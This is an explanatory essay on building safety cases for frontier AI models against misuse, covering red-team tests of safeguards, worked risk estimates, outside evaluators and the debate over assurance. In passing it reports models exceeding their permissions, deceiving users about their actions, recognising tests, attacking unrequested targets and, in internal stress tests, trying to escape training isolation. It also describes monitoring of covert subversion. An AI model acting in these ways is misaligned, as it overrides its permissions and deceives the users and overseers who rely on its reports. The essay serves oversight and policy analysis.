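The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do, and limits on how often a model may recognise tests before the developer has to stop. Both measures respond to problems testers had encountered that year. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by the public. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

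By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to escape from its training systems, to test whether the isolation still holds. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by November because the model exceeded its permissions and deceived users about its actions, so its internal reviews can stop a release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full adoption of the proposal would be a huge improvement but does not know whether it would be enough. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a manager can base a veto only on the evidence that staff present.

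### An example case for a closed model

Suppose a company wants to claim that, for the next six months, the public version of its model, with its safeguards in place, will not increase the expected harm from novices trying to make a known biological weapon by more than an agreed amount. This claim doesn't cover experts, new weapons, cyberattacks or anything the model might do without being instructed to. Each of these would need a separate case.

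*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could test its safeguards. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the model, with its safeguards on, to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. If the developer would have banned a member's account, it adds the time needed to get a new one, which a separate team measures.

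Clymer and colleagues describe a red team with an incentive to succeed, because its members earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company. The members have at least as many resources as the novices in the claim, whom the paper defines as having little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer may use the team's successful prompts to repair the safeguards only as it would during normal deployment. Otherwise, it could train the model to resist only these testers.

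The table sets out the evidence that the example claim needs.

| Evidence | What the case requires | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models agreed in advance | Outside experts approve the routes to harm and the pass marks before testing | Companies publish thresholds, mostly in vague terms |
| Independent elicitation | Outsiders test the unprotected model with at least an attacker's time and tools | Partly, for the leading closed models |
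| Human trials | Novices, and experts for any wider claim, do practical work with the current model | One large trial of novices, with mid-2025 models |
| Safeguard tests | Adaptive attacks on each layer and on all layers together | Partly, by companies and AISI |
| Monitoring | A measured detection rate for planted misuse | Monitoring exists, but published cases do not reveal what it misses |
| Incident reports | Prompt disclosure of bypasses, harm and near misses | Some reports, under different rules |
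| Expiry date | The claim lapses after a set time or a major change | Periodic review, which is weaker |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company can test thoroughly for weapons and hacking and still have no procedure for noticing other dangers.

Incident reporting has improved since the summer. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a framework for investigating and disclosing misconduct by models, which OpenAI published with six initial reports. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices from American agencies, including notifying the government and confirming that a model is contained before it resumes work. The framework and the practices both concern models that act without permission.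 To support the claim about novices, the company would also need reports of people who got past the safeguards.

The nearest equivalent to the expiry date is a duty to review. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its model reports need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Under periodic review, the old conclusion stands until someone decides to change it, whereas a true expiry date would stop the company from relying on it unless someone renewed it.

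### Where the closed-model case is weakest

Clymer and colleagues assume that their hypothetical assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along one route. No company could assume this about its leading model in late 2026. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers, and OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber. The developer of such a model therefore needs several cases, and the one about novices may be the easiest to make.

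The example also relies on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues defended this partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models now recognise many tests, so a developer would need new evidence for this claim.

The company's response time is just as important. Clymer and colleagues allow a developer one month to repair its safeguards or restrict access once it sees the risk rising. In their simulation, after someone discovers a general bypass, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so one month is fast enough. That is plausibly true for biology, where an attempt takes weeks or months, but one month is too slow for cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range took 15.4 hours, so a single copy could make about 47 such attempts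 in a month, one after another. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

Finally, the safeguards have to stay in place. The example case includes the judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. For a model that can take over company networks, a foreign intelligence service could well be both. A case for such a model would need evidence about the company's security against theft, which tests of the model do not provide.

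### An example case for an open-weight release

The publisher of an open-weight model could claim that nobody who spends up to $10 million on further training can get substantially more help with a known biological weapon than existing open models already give. This claim specifies a budget and a comparison but has no time limit. Although the publisher can state when it collected its evidence, it cannot stop people from using the model after that date.

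The case for an open-weight model has to rest mostly on the model's inability to enable the harm, so the evidence about capability must be much stronger than for the closed model. Outside experts would have to agree on the attacker's budget and the comparison models before testing, or the publisher could choose a weak attacker and a strong rival model. Independent testers would then repeat the kind of worst-case training that OpenAI did on gpt-oss, using the best closed models to prepare the training material, as a future attacker might. They would also have to leave a margin for tools that do not yet exist. OpenAI's study shows that a developer can do much of this work, but it tested a 2025 model.

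A human trial able to detect a 1.4-fold increase in novices' success rate, from 10% without AI to 14% with it, would need 1,030 people per group. It would cost about $26 million at Active Site's cost per person. For a large company, the delay would be a bigger obstacle than the cost, because the human trials would have to finish before the model's release.

A publisher could reasonably cite Active Site's existing result instead, but only if its model is clearly weaker than the ones in that trial. The strongest open models of late 2026 probably don't meet that condition.

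Safeguard tests add little to the open-weight case. Monitoring and incident reports can warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but Goemans and colleagues point out that monitoring may not catch harm from an open model in time. A publisher could partly make up for the missing expiry date by offering the model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. It would learn how people misuse the model while it could still withhold the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a short version of this.

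### A worked estimate of yearly risk

Both example claims refer to an amount of harm, so someone has to estimate it. Suppose that five groups a year make a serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of success without AI. These figures are invented. The chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 = 4.9 percent

If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, about the Active Site trial's best estimate for a typical task, the yearly chance rises to 6.8 percent. At 2.62, the top of the trial's range, it rises to 12.4 percent. Applying those ratios to real attacks is a large assumption. The table shows how changing the other inputs affects the result.

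| Attempts a year | Success rate without AI | Risk ratio | Yearly chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 1 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.4 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 1% | 2.62 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.62 | 23.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.62 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 2.62 | 50.4% |

Without AI, the yearly chances in the last two rows would be 0.5 and 22.6 percent. The same risk ratio adds 0.8 percentage points to the first and 28 to the second. Tests of people and models can narrow the estimate of the risk ratio. No test of a model measures how many groups will try, how often they would succeed without AI, or how many people a successful attack would kill. Intelligence agencies may know something about how many groups will try, but a company's safety team generally will not.

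If safeguards deny help to 90 percent of attackers, the average success rate at a risk ratio of 2.62 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.62, or about 1.16 percent. The yearly chance then falls from 12.4 to 5.7 percent, close to the 4.9 percent without AI.

### A published risk model

Clymer and colleagues offer a more detailed calculation, which they call an uplift model. They define the expected yearly damage as

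*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The model's uplift is *R* with the protected AI minus *R* without any AI.

In this model, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Suppose a novice makes ten requests a day and has a 4 percent chance of success after 200 requests. Without safeguards, the 200 requests take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards for all of them takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 4 percent only after 60 days. The more attackers give up before then, the more the safeguards reduce the risk. A red team can measure the 40-day delay, but experts have to estimate how long attackers would keep trying.

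The calculation treats the number of attempts as fixed, although an easier attack may attract more people, and it assumes that AI helps only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that overly cautious estimates would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

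Goemans and colleagues had rejected numerical thresholds a few months earlier, arguing that nobody could yet evaluate them reliably and that attaching test results to one would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. The worked estimate supports their concern about absolute figures. At a risk ratio of 2.62, the AI adds 0.081 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.0081 with them. With safeguards, the added harm is 81 expected deaths a year if a success kills 10,000 people on average, less than one if it kills 100, and 8,100 if it kills a million.

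But the safeguards cut the added harm by 90 percent in all of these cases, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out. A developer can therefore have much better evidence for how much its safeguards reduce the added risk than for a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Numerical models are useful for estimating that reduction and for finding which unknown matters most.

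### Who checks the evidence

An outside review adds the most assurance when the reviewers can test the weakest claims in the company's safety case. If they check only whether the company followed its own procedures, they may approve a company that carefully ran the wrong tests.

| Outside check | What it examines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | Evidence about models' conduct | Agreements signed in November 2026 |
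| RAND and METR's Canary project | Evidence about models still in development | Developing methods |
| California's SB 813 | Possibly evidence, depending on the criteria | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors' registration and independence | Signed in September 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Annual audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Mainly procedures | Voluntary |

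The embedded evaluators come closest to checking a safety case claim by claim. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion (covert action against the developer's intentions). The claims are that training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

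Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

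These first assessments focus on models' own conduct and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. They will probably provide little evidence about whether a novice can get help with a weapon. RAND's *Canary* describes a more relevant project, in which RAND and METR are developing methods to test models for misuse and autonomy risks before release, with support for biosecurity research. The project's philanthropic funding should make it less dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

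Under SB 813, a California state agency will designate independent verification organisations it considers expert enough to evaluate AI risks. These organisations could examine the evidence behind a safety case if the agency's criteria require it. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. This makes audits more trustworthy but does not determine what auditors examine. The Associated Press reported that the White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

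Illinois's annual audits could be demanding or almost meaningless, depending on the standard auditors apply. If that standard is the company's own framework, a vague framework is easy to satisfy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. The median framework scored 18 percent, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 percent. According to the study, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company can therefore reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

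Companies have begun to ask for compulsory checks. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but CAISI could not approve or block a release (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The blueprint also proposes federal rules similar to SB 315. The government would then see the evidence, but the company would still decide whether it was good enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could settle threat models and pass marks in advance, though its founders would be setting standards for themselves.

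### Can this evidence amount to reasonable assurance?

People who think current evaluations can give reasonable assurance usually point to layered safeguards. OpenAI says its protections are layered so that if one fails, others prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. If three layers each miss one harmful project in ten and fail independently, only one project in a thousand gets through. A biological attack also takes months, which gives the provider time to repair a bypass. On this view, a company has to show that it will catch and correct failures faster than attackers can exploit them, not that its model is harmless. Auditors in other fields also accept a high level of confidence rather than certainty.

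This argument is persuasive for a closed model, a slow attack and an attacker without unusual skills. It depends on the layers failing independently, which is the claim developers have done least to demonstrate. It is much weaker for fast cyberattacks, and an open-weight publisher can hardly use it.

Others consider assurance out of reach with present methods. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, identifies six problems with the policies that guide companies' decisions. Several models might cause a catastrophe together, or one might contribute through a long and indirect chain of events. Companies define their safety levels loosely and set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. Red teaming has basic limits, and companies need to be accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe. She wants companies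 to revise their frameworks substantially or supplement them with others that address these problems.

The first two problems she raises are the hardest to answer, because a safety case normally covers one model and a list of known routes to harm. The operator who attacked Mexican government agencies, for example, used Claude and GPT-4.1 in combination. Goemans and colleagues concede that uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for safety cases. Her position is very hard to refute when applied to the broad claim that a model will not enable mass-casualty harm. It is less convincing for narrow claims about particular users, routes and periods, where most of the missing evidence is expensive but obtainable.

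A sceptic can object that the demand for assurance is misplaced because the evidence of added risk is weak. The largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, no known mass-casualty attack has depended on an AI model, and attackers already have search engines, open-source hacking tools and older models. Nobody requires a search engine's owner to prove that it will never help a terrorist. Requiring strict proof before release also delays tools for defenders and medical researchers and favours large companies that can afford the tests, and regulators could always ask for more.

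In biology, sceptics can reasonably object to treating every new model as a probable catastrophe, but neither the 2025 trial nor the absence of attacks rules out a substantial effect from current models. Sceptics also have good reason to want larger trials with these models, because if those trials found no benefit either, regulators would have much better grounds for asking less of developers. In cyber, the sceptical position became hard to defend in 2026, when models took over simulated networks unaided and broke into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.
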